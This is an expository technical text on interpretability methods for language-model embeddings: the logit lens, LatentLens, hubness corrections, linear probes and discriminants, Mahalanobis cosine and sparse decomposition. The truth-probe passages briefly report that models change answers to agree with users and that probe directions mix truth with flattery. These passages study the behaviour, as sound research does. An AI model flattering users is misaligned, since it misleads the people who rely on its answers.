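A language model contains two tables of vectors whose rows are labelled by token. One holds the input embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up for each token it reads. The simplest lookup compares h with every row of this table by cosine similarity. This makes most sense for vectors at the model's input, since later layers add information that no input embedding contains.

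The other table is the output matrix, which the model uses to predict the next token. The logit lens, proposed in 2020, applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, gives the formula for layer l as

p_l = softmax(W · Norm(h_l)),

where Norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is the output matrix. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The logit lens therefore produces a normalised profile over the whole vocabulary, although people usually read only the top few tokens.

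The logit lens takes the dot product of the activation with each row of W, so the length of the rows matters. If the normalised activation is (0.8, 0.6), a token with the row (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine and a dot product of 1. A token with the row (3, 0) has a cosine of only 0.8 but a dot product of 2.4, so the logit lens ranks it first. The model ranks its own predictions the same way, but the most likely next word may not describe what the vector represents. For example, when an image contained the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato" for a vector that LatentLens labelled "couch".

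LatentLens replaces both tables with the store of caption activations described earlier. It compares h with each stored activation by cosine similarity, and the best match may come from a different layer than h. Each label comes with its caption, for example "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". When the model splits a word into pieces, as in "b + elf + ry", LatentLens uses the caption to turn a match with one piece into the whole word "belfry", while the other two methods would return only a fragment.

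### How often the labels fit

The researchers tested the three reference sets on vision-language models, which let a language model take in images. A vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and a connector maps this vector into the language model's input space. The mapped vector, called a visual token, passes through the model's layers as a word token does, but has no word attached to it.

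The test covered 15 such models. The researchers built nine by combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with three vision encoders, and trained only the connectors. The other six were existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the nine models, they sampled 100 image patches and looked up the top five labels at nine layers. These are the averages over all 15 models and their layers:

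| Reference vectors | Score | Label | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | cosine | token | 32% |
| Output matrix (logit lens) | dot product | token | 24% |
| Stored activations (*LatentLens*) | cosine | word in a caption | 68% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The logit lens worked for under 25% of visual tokens in the early layers of all nine purpose-built models, but for 60 to 80% in the late layers of those based on OLMo. Input embeddings worked for 34 to 62% in the OLMo models and for less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. Stored activations worked for 60 to 85% at most layers of nearly all nine models, but their averages in the existing models ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model is therefore wrong for these last two,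 although stored activations gave the highest average in both.

GPT-5 decided which tokens counted as interpretable. It received the image with a red box around the region and the five candidate words, without their captions, because whole captions made its judgements less consistent. A word could fit by naming something visible in the region, by expressing a related idea or by naming something elsewhere in the image. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

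κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their value was 0.68, which implies a chance agreement of about 51%. The judge's agreement is therefore about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. This is enough to distinguish 68% from 32%, but not to distinguish results that differ by only a few points.

The rule is lenient because a token passes if just one of its five words fits. If each word had an independent 5% chance of fitting, 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of tokens would pass. At 20% per word, 67% would pass. Real neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the share of fitting words is probably higher than 20%, but a 68% pass rate does not mean that a typical label has a 68% chance of being right.

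Two of the paper's experiments show how many visual tokens can pass without a specific description. After only 100 training steps, when the connector had learned almost nothing, 12% passed. When a connector was trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, about 38% of its tokens passed, with a few generic labels such as "upper", "background" and "outside". For the same model trained on captions, 72% passed.

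### What the reference set contributes

Since all three methods described the same visual tokens, the differences between them must come from the references and the way of scoring. The number of references explains little. When the researchers kept random samples of the stored activations, the average for three of the models changed as follows:

| Share of stored activations kept | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
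|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

One thousandth of the store contains fewer vectors than these models' vocabularies have tokens, yet it did far better than the 32% average for input embeddings, so the kind of vector seems to matter more than the number. A larger store mainly offers more precise captions, which barely affect the score on a test with one fitting word in five.

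Activations may work better than input embeddings because the vision encoder has already combined information from across the image, so its output resembles words that the language model has processed in context. Even at the first layer, visual tokens were usually most similar to text activations from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. The researchers looked for the very large coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel had found in other models and saw no systematic evidence that they caused this match.

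The tuned lens adds a learned correction to the logit lens, training a small linear adjustment for each layer so that each layer's predictions match those of the last layer. Compared with the logit lens, it raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 points in one of the four models tested and lowered it in the other three. This makes sense if the problem is that the logit lens reads predictions at all, since the adjustment only improves the predictions from early activations.

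The choice of captions affects individual labels. For 20 visual tokens, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the matching captions over six rounds and kept the versions with the highest cosines. This raised the best cosine for 17 tokens, and for seven of those a different word became the closest match. The store contains only descriptions of image regions, so labels for scientific images, for example, may be poor. Retraining the connector with another random seed left the interpretable share almost unchanged, but on average only 2.5 of the top five tokens stayed the same.

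None of this shows that the model uses the information the labels describe. A vector can resemble the activation of "clocks" while later layers do not use whatever makes the two similar. The researchers tried deleting interpretable or uninterpretable visual tokens and comparing the resulting captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report. Good labels evidently do not guarantee good output either. Models with the vision encoder DINOv2 had shares of interpretable tokens comparable to the others, yet their captions scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, against 6.6 to 7.1 for the rest.

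### Words with several senses

A further weakness of a table with one vector per word is that a word's nearest neighbours may reflect only its most common meaning. Suppose the financial sense of "bank" has the direction (1, 0), the river sense has the direction (0, 1), and the word's fixed vector is their average weighted by use. If four in five uses are financial, the vector is (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.97 with the financial direction and 0.24 with the river direction. A lookup on this vector returns "loan", "deposit" and other financial words, while words related to rivers fall below rank k.

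The same mixing is a problem when "bank" is a reference vector. An activation from a sentence about a riverside has a cosine of only 0.24 with it, so "bank" may not appear in the list. If it does appear, the reader cannot tell from the label which sense matched.

References taken from words in context can keep a word's senses apart. The activations of "bank" in "river with a muddy bank" and "cash machine outside the bank" are separate references, and the reader can see from the caption which sense matched. *LatentLens* compared the label alone with the label and the words before it in 50 cases that the judge had accepted. The context improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and misled in 8%. Most of these cases concerned detail rather than a choice between senses, so they are only indirect evidence that context separates senses.

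Two features of the method limit how well it separates senses. These language models process text from left to right, so a token's activation reflects only that token and the ones before it. In "the bank of the river", the activation of "bank" cannot contain any information about "river". The method also stores at most 20 activations per token, so it can miss rare senses. If a sense accounts for 5% of a word's occurrences, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it.

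### Hubs

In a lookup, hubs, the vectors mentioned earlier that are close to very many others, put the same label on unrelated embeddings.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, traced hubs to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. For each point x in a set, they counted N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. The average of N_k is always k, because every point lists k neighbours. If some points appear on hundreds of lists, others must appear on few or none. Skewness measures this imbalance and is 0 for a symmetric distribution. The skewness of N_k was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100 for 10,000 random points with normally distributed coordinates, using k = 5 and ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

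The hubs are the points that happen to lie closer to the centre. If the d coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance from a point x to the other points is

‖x‖² + d.

In 100 dimensions, most points have a length near 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A typical point is therefore about √(100 + 100) = 14.1 away from the others. A point of length 8.6, two standard deviations shorter, is only about √(74 + 100) = 13.2 away. In three dimensions, a central position helps little because 10,000 points are dense enough for most of them to have close neighbours. In 100 dimensions, almost all points are far apart, so a small advantage is enough to put a point on many nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, this advantage keeps growing as dimensions are added, once there are enough of them.

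Cosine similarity produced no such hubs for the normal data, but it did for random points with coordinates between 0 and 1. This is probably because points with only positive coordinates share a common direction, and the vectors closest to that direction have fairly high cosines with all the rest. The normal points are centred on the origin, so no direction is more central than another. Centring should therefore remove some hubs, but probably not all, because real data form clusters. Across 50 real datasets, hubs tended to lie near the centres of clusters rather than near the overall mean.

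Hubs also occur in language models' next-token predictions, and some of them are useful. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) gave five language models 50,000 short passages from each of three collections and listed the ten most likely next tokens for each passage. For every model and collection, at least one token appeared on more than 10,000 lists. The main hubs were frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, which are often good predictions. For one model, the top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not.

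Nielsen and colleagues therefore advise against removing these hubs. Their results concern predictions at the last layer, but if the logit lens produces the same pattern at earlier layers, its lists will contain many words that are reasonable predictions but don't help describe the vector. Nielsen and colleagues also compared model vectors by ordinary distance. They found hubs that did not reflect sensible predictions, and they recommend a correction for such comparisons.

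LatentLens uses uncorrected cosines. During the project, the researchers noticed that visual tokens without a meaningful label often shared the same nearest input embeddings. Hubs would produce this pattern, but so would background patches with similar content.

### Correcting for hubs with local rescaling

A common correction lowers the score of references that are similar to many embeddings. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced it as cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS. For an embedding x and a reference y, the corrected score is

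CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y).

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its K nearest references, and r(y) is the average cosine between y and its K nearest embeddings in a sample of the embeddings to be described. A hub has a large r(y), so its score drops more than the scores of other references.

Suppose the sample contains one embedding of a turtle and one of a truck, and "thing" is a hub:

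| | thing | reptile | vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the turtle | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Cosine with the truck | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| r(y), with K = 2 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| CSLS for the turtle | 0.025 | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| CSLS for the truck | 0.025 | −0.70 | 0.20 |

By plain cosine, both embeddings get the label "thing". For the turtle, r(x) is (0.60 + 0.55)/2 = 0.575, so the corrected score is 1.10 − 0.575 − 0.325 = 0.20 for "reptile" and 1.20 − 0.575 − 0.60 = 0.025 for "thing". With the correction, the turtle gets the label "reptile" and the truck gets "vehicle". Since r(x) is the same for every reference, it doesn't change the order of labels for one embedding and only affects comparisons of scores between embeddings.

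Conneau and colleagues tested the correction on translation, where the right answers are known. They rotated the word vectors of one language into the space of another and searched 200,000 words for the nearest neighbour of each of 1,500 test words. With a rotation learned from a dictionary, CSLS improved accuracy in all twelve language directions, by 2.1 to 7.2 points. English-to-Spanish accuracy, for example, rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. Accuracy in finding the Italian translations of English sentences rose more, from 42.6% to 66.1%. Results were essentially the same for K = 5, 10 and 50.

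CSLS is still used to match different kinds of data. *MINER* (2026), which searches for rare objects in images, uses it rather than the inverted softmax, which has a parameter that needs tuning on separate data. *SATTC* (2026), which matches brain recordings with images, found that a few image classes appeared on the lists of many recordings while rare classes seldom appeared. A fixed K did not suit both sparse and dense regions, so *SATTC* adapts K to the density around each recording and class.

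The correction can also do harm when a reference is close to many embeddings for good reason. *ADELT* (2023), which matches keywords between programming libraries, found no hub problem in its data and warns that CSLS may hurt when there are few valid candidates. The same can happen with concepts if the sample is too narrow. Replacing the truck in the example with a second turtle that has the same cosines as the first raises r(y) for "reptile" from 0.325 to 0.55. The corrected scores become −0.025 for "reptile" and 0.025 for "thing", so both turtles get the label "thing" again.

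## Learned linear readouts

Cosine scores and nearest-neighbour lists use fixed reference vectors, so shared directions, very large coordinates and hubs can distort them. A learned readout gets its weights from labelled examples, and training can cancel whatever doesn't help detect the concept. This requires labels for every concept, and it can be unclear how much of a readout's success comes from the embedding and how much from the training.

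### Fitting the weights

Suppose we have n embeddings x₁ to x_n, each with a label tᵢ that is 1 if the text is about reptiles and −1 if it isn't. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (tᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The sum measures how far the scores are from the labels. The last term, known as regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. Ridge regression also works with graded labels, such as the number of volunteers who mentioned a turtle's shell (23 out of 30).

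Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and minimises

−Σᵢ log σ(tᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖².

Large scores on the correct side add much more to the ridge sum than to the logistic sum. For example, a reptile text with a score of 5 adds (1 − 5)² = 16 to the ridge sum but only 0.007 to the logistic sum.

Regularisation matters because embeddings have many coordinates. With d coordinates, a linear readout can separate any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, unless the examples are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 examples, it can therefore fit random labels. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no solution, because larger weights can always bring the predicted probabilities closer to the correct labels of 0 and 1. The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which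 trains the readout on part of the data with each candidate λ and keeps the λ that gives the fewest errors on the rest.

### Many concepts and rare concepts

A readout for n concepts has n rows of weights, each producing one score. Two common ways to turn these scores into probabilities are to apply a sigmoid to each score separately or to apply a softmax to all of them, which makes the probabilities sum to one. If the scores are 3 for "reptile", 3 for "animal" and −2 for "food", separate sigmoids give 0.95, 0.95 and 0.12, while the softmax gives 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. A turtle is both a reptile and an animal, but only the sigmoids can give both concepts a high probability. If all three scores drop by 8, the sigmoid values fall below 0.01, but the softmax values stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. A softmax therefore suits lists where exactly one concept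 applies, such as the topic of a news article, while separate sigmoids suit lists where several concepts or none may apply.

With separate sigmoids, someone has to choose the probability above which a concept counts as present. Accuracy is a poor guide to this choice because most concepts in a long list are absent from most texts. If 1% of 10,000 texts are about reptiles, a readout that never flags a text as being about reptiles is right 99% of the time. A readout that flags 90 of the 100 reptile texts and 5% of the others produces 495 false positives, so only 15% of the texts it flags are about reptiles.

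When the probabilities are accurate, a cut-off of 0.5 minimises the number of errors. If missing a reptile is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. But the probabilities are accurate only if the concept is as common in use as it was in training. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained readouts for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, and used a cut-off of 0.5. They then applied the readouts to 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences contained the concept. The odds that the concept was present therefore fell from 1:1 in training to 1:15 in the stories. If nothing else differed between the training texts and the stories, the constant b should drop by ln 15 ≈ 2.7, which has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.94.

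### From the difference of means to the discriminant

Let μ₁ be the average embedding of the examples with the concept, μ₀ the average of those without it, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀. The simplest learned readout uses δ as its weights. Semantic projection, which averages the differences between "large" words and "small" words, is a readout of this kind.

Whether δ is a good choice depends on how the embeddings vary within each class. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of this variation, or noise, and assume that it is the same in both classes. For any weights w, the ratio of the gap between the classes to the spread within them is

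SNR(w) = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw).

The AUC, a standard measure of separation, is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, AUC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the weights that maximize the SNR also maximize the AUC.

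To find them, write u = Σ^(1/2)w and q = Σ^(−1/2)δ. The SNR becomes (u · q)/‖u‖, which is highest when u points in the same direction as q. Translating back gives

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

This is linear discriminant analysis, which is equivalent to whitening the embeddings with the within-class covariance and then taking the difference of means. If the noise is equal in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the discriminant points in the same direction as δ, so the difference of means is already optimal.

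An invented example shows what happens when the noise is unequal. Suppose the first of two coordinates rises by 1 when a text is about reptiles, and both coordinates vary with how formal the text is. Then δ = (1, 0). Let the noise have variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means reads only the first coordinate, so its SNR is 1 and its AUC is Φ(0.71) = 0.76. The discriminant is

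Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −0.9)/0.19,

so its weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The noise in x₁ − 0.9x₂ has a variance of only 0.19, because the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. The gap between the classes is still 1, which gives an SNR of 2.29 and an AUC of 0.95. The second coordinate contains no information about reptiles, yet using it raises the AUC by 0.19.

Ridge regression covers the range between the two methods. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its weights are proportional to (Σ + κI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and κ = λ/n. In the example, these are (1, −0.9/(1 + κ)):

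| κ | Weights | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 0.78 |
| very large (difference of means) | (1, 0) | 0.76 |

Logistic regression also approaches the discriminant when there is plenty of data and the penalty is small. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the log odds are exactly Σ⁻¹δ · x plus a constant, which is the form logistic regression assumes.

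The table shows the penalty's effect when Σ is known and stays the same, which makes the penalty look harmful. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated in the new texts, the weights (1, −0.9) add noise instead of cancelling it, and their AUC drops to 0.70, while the difference of means still has an AUC of 0.76. Estimating Σ from too few examples has a similar effect, because the readout then cancels correlations that exist only in the sample. A stronger penalty makes the readout depend less on such correlations but somewhat lowers its accuracy on familiar data.

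### The reading direction and the concept direction

In the example, the concept moves an embedding along (1, 0), but the best direction for reading it is (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem for brain recordings, where researchers had taken large classifier weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. In one of the paper's examples, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best readout subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get weights of equal size, although the second contains no brain signal. In another example, a channel without any information about the task gets twice the weight of the channel that has it, so a surgeon who relied on such weights could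 cut in the wrong place.

The same mistake is possible with the rows of a learned readout. Suppose another concept, "weather", moves embeddings along (0, −1), at right angles to the "reptile" direction. In the "reptile" row, (1, −0.9), the weight of −0.9 only removes the effect of formality. Someone who treats this row as the concept vector for "reptile" finds that its cosine with the "weather" direction is 0.67 and may conclude that the model associates reptiles with weather. Searching for the words nearest to the row, or adding the row to an embedding to make it "more reptilian", would have the same problem. The size of the error depends on the noise. With a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the weights would be (1, −0.1), which is only 6 degrees from the concept direction.

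Haufe and colleagues also give a way to recover the concept direction from the weights. For a single readout, it is proportional to

a = Σ_x w,

where Σ_x is the covariance of all the embeddings, including the difference between the classes. In the example, Σ_x(1, −0.9) = (0.44, 0), which points along (1, 0) as it should. For several readouts at once, the formula is A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹, where the columns of W are the weights and Σ_s is the covariance of their scores. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings of neural activity* used this version to find out which brain areas contributed to a speech decoder. The recovered direction is meant for interpretation. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* advises against using it for prediction, and in the example, doing so would reduce the AUC from 0.95 to 0.76.

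Artificial neural networks allow a direct test because researchers can add a concept to an input and measure how the activation moves. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), for example by inserting timestamps into photographs of skin lesions. They compared the measured movement with the difference of means and with the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier. The difference of means was closer to the measured movement on all three datasets and in all 13 layers tested, but the support vector machine's weights separated the images better.

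The difference of means is therefore usually the better concept vector for cosine comparisons, while the discriminant or logistic regression is usually better for detecting the concept. But the difference of means also includes everything else that differs between the two groups. If the reptile texts in the example were more formal on average, δ would have a positive second coordinate, and neither the difference of means nor Haufe's formula would remove it.

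Evidence from steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output, is less clear. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained readouts to distinguish true statements from false ones in several domains, then used the resulting weights to steer Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. A direction trained on all domains slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, changing the difference in log-probability by −0.07. Domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average. Being easy to read evidently does not make a direction useful for steering. But all of these directions came from classifier weights and some helped, so the difference between reading directions and concept directions can't be the whole explanation. Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction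 mixes factual truth with flattery of the user, which the training data included.

### Is the classifier doing the work?

A common objection to learned readouts is that their accuracy may depend more on what the classifier learned from the labels than on how the embedding is organized. For example, an embedding might record only which words occur in a text, with one coordinate per word. Given enough labels, a readout can detect reptiles well by assigning positive weights to "turtle", "snake" and "lizard", even though nothing in the embedding groups these animals together. Researchers have several replies, each of which rules out a different explanation for a readout's success.

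One way to check a learned readout is to measure how much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for this in 2019. They gave each word a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred, so a readout can only learn the labels word by word. If it predicts them nearly as well as the real concept, its success with the concept may also be memorisation. If it does much worse on the random labels, memorising words doesn't fully explain that success.

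Abdelwahab and colleagues use a different control with a similar name, in which they shuffle the labels of the training texts and test on texts with their true labels. A readout trained this way should score at chance however much it can memorise, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the true ones. The control can reveal faults in the experiment, such as test texts that leaked into the training data in some form, but it does not measure the classifier's capacity.

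A readout with fewer weights has less capacity to memorise its training texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues projected the embeddings onto a small number of principal axes, which they computed from sentences unrelated to any of the four concepts. Readouts with fewer than 80 weights still had good accuracy, although the embeddings of their main model have 4,096 coordinates. The training set for ambition contains about 8,300 texts, far too many for 80 weights to memorise. The readouts could still be responding to a simple cue, such as typical words for ambition, which 80 weights could easily pick up.

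Their results for the model's input layer rule out one such cue, the last token. At that layer, the last token's vector reflects only that token, and accuracy was close to 50%. A stricter baseline uses the average of all the input vectors, which reflects the words in a text but not how they combine. Only accuracy above that baseline shows that the model adds information beyond which words appear.

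Testing on held-out categories shows whether a readout generalises beyond its training examples. A readout for reptiles trained on turtles and snakes should also respond to lizards. The experiments on truth used five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and the readouts for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC above 0.95 within each kind. Readouts trained on one kind also worked well on the other four, which they could not have done by memorising facts specific to that kind. But they largely failed to detect answers that the model had changed to agree with the user.

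A shared direction can exist even when readouts fail to transfer between domains. When Ying and colleagues trained one readout on all the domains together, it worked well on all of them, including those where transfer had failed. The earlier readouts had mixed general cues with cues specific to their own domain. The embedding also affects transfer. A readout trained on definitions and on factual, logical and fictional statements detected flattering answers with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but only 0.62 in the version trained for chat. Both used the same type of classifier, so the classifier alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

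Finally, one can test the embedding without training anything. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, make two kinds of small change to a sentence. They insert an article such as "the", which should barely affect the meaning, or the word "not", which should affect it a lot. Then they compute the cosine between the original and each changed sentence and measure how much the two distributions of cosines overlap, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical). These are the results for 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of skills:

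| Model | Overlap |
|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch sentence model) | 0.02 |
| LaBSE (multilingual sentence model) | 0.20 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 |
| fastText, Dutch word vectors | 0.67 |
| MPNet (English sentence model) | 0.98 |

No classifier is involved, so the low overlap for GroNLP must come from the embedding and the cosine. But it doesn't have to reflect meaning, since TF-IDF has no representation of meaning and still does better than fastText. This is probably because TF-IDF gives more weight to rare words, and "not" is rarer than "the" in descriptions of skills. The overlap also doesn't show which of the two changes has the larger effect. With fastText, adding "not" changed the vectors less than adding an article did.

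A high overlap is equally hard to interpret. As Keuren and colleagues point out, the cosine combines all coordinates, so a change in only one of 700 may have almost no effect on it. A learned readout could still find that change. A success in a classifier-free test therefore can't be due to a classifier, but the test can miss information that is present.

### Comparing readouts by the scores they give

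The cosine between two readouts' weights is an unreliable test of whether they detect the same thing, because weights on coordinates that hardly vary have little effect on the scores but can have a large effect on the cosine. If the second coordinate is the same for every embedding, the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) rank all embeddings identically, although their cosine is −0.8.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity avoids this by weighting the comparison with the covariance Σ_x of the embeddings:

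cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣ_x v / (√(uᵀΣ_x u) √(vᵀΣ_x v)).

This is the correlation between the scores that the readouts u and v give to the same data, so it is 1 in the example with the constant coordinate. It uses Σ_x, rather than the inverse of Σ_x used in whitening, because it compares weights rather than embeddings. Like the scores, it stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates.

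Ying and colleagues trained a readout on each of their truth datasets and tested it on all the others. They then compared it with the readout trained on the test domain, using the covariance of the test data. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two predicted the AUC on the new domain almost perfectly along a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 (the share of the variation that the line explains). The plain cosine reached 0.56. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the analysis with separate halves of the data for training and testing, and extended it to other models and concepts:

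| Model and task | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender of authors or people described | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Ignoring the correlations between coordinates and using only their variances reduced the R² for the language benchmarks from 0.94 to 0.002, so standardising the coordinates would not be enough.

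The same paper offers a proof of why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the SNR of the readout on the new data and z the highest SNR that any linear readout can reach there. If v is the discriminant for the new data, then

cos_Σ = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)),

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) when z is large. The AUC is Φ(s/√2). Both rise with s and level off in a similar way. When s goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the Mahalanobis cosine goes from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71 and the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92. Each step raises the AUC by about 0.6 times as much as the cosine.

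The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common, that scores are normally distributed within each class, and that the reference readout is the discriminant. Fitting all tasks with a single straight line also requires a large z. In the worked example, z is only 2.29, and the difference of means has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.59 with the discriminant. If z were very large, the same AUC of 0.76 would give a cosine of 0.45. In simulations, the common R² fell to 0.67 when z was between 0.1 and 2 and to 0.84 when the classes were very unequal in size, but non-normal scores had little effect. On the real data, using a difference of means as the reference readout lowered the common R² to 0.79.

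In all the real datasets, z was above 20, which would mean perfect separation. This is probably partly due to overfitting, because the researchers computed z on the training half, where these models have more coordinates than there are examples. The fit to the held-out AUC is an empirical result that does not depend on that estimate of z.

The measure has limited practical use because computing it requires a readout trained on labelled data from the new domain, and anyone with those labels can measure the AUC directly. It is mainly useful for showing that a low plain cosine between two sets of weights is weak evidence that they detect different things.

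### Does the direction stay the same?

A learned direction also depends on which examples were in the training set. The usual check is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the training set with replacement, refits the readout and compares the new direction with the original. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did this 200 times for readouts of moral concepts such as care and sanctity. The mean cosine with the original direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15. These figures somewhat overstate how closely readouts trained on separate data would agree, because a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples.

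Whether a learned readout is stable across refits depends on which quantity is compared. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) refitted a detector of AI-generated images five times. One version of the detector reduces each embedding to eight learned axes and combines them into one score. Measured by covariance-weighted cosine, the combined direction was reproducible but the individual axes were not. Interpreting each axis as a concept would have given a different account after every refit, although the detector gave nearly the same scores.

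Conversely, good readouts can have very different weights. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) used ridge regression to read environmental properties from satellite embeddings with 64 coordinates. Readouts trained on the whole continental United States explained between 84% (precipitation) and 98% (elevation) of the variance. Readouts trained on the 100 nearest neighbours of a location pointed in different directions, with an average cosine to the national readout of 0.14 for precipitation and 0.36 for elevation, compared with 0.10 for random directions.

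Rahman and colleagues suggest that the embedding space is curved, so the direction for "wetter" varies by location, or that the local readouts capture relationships that hold only locally. The plain cosine may also contribute, because many different directions fit almost equally well with 100 examples for 64 weights, and it counts differences between them that hardly affect the scores. A covariance-weighted cosine would measure how much the local and national readouts' scores differ on real locations.

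A stable direction can still be wrong. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which reads chemical properties from embeddings of molecules, found a median bootstrap cosine close to 1 for nearly all properties, but warns that the directions may still reflect confounding factors. For example, if every reptile in a set of photographs sits on grass, every resample of the set will give a direction that mixes reptile and grass in the same way.

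## Sparse decomposition into concepts

Cosine scoring and readouts with separate sigmoids score each concept independently. An embedding of "song" therefore scores highly on "song", "tune", "melody" and any other near-synonym in the concept list, so its profile looks diffuse even if the embedding represents a single idea. Sparse decomposition instead selects concepts jointly, searching for a few whose weighted vectors add up to the embedding.

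### Reconstruction error and penalty

Let C be a matrix with the concept vectors c₁ to c_n as its columns, known as the dictionary, and let w₁ to w_n be their weights. The decomposition of an embedding x consists of the weights that minimise

‖x − Cw‖² + 2λ(w₁ + … + w_n), with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and minimizing it keeps the weighted sum close to x. The second term is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights. Because weights cannot be negative, the method cannot represent an embedding as "reptile minus furniture".

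The penalty λ works as a threshold. The residual r = x − Cw is the part of x that the chosen concepts leave out. At the minimum, cᵢ · r equals λ for every concept with a positive weight and is at most λ for all the others. A concept therefore gets a weight of exactly 0 if the chosen concepts already cover most of what it could explain.

Suppose "song" has the vector (1, 0), "tune" has (0.9, 0.44), and x is the vector for "song". The cosines are 1 and 0.9, so the normalised profile is 53% and 47%. With λ close to 0, the decomposition gives weights of about 1 and 0, because "song" rebuilds x exactly and any weight on "tune" would make the second coordinate nonzero. With λ = 0.25, the weight of "song" falls to 0.75 and the residual is (0.25, 0). The residual's dot product with "tune" is 0.225, which is below λ, so the weight of "tune" stays at 0.

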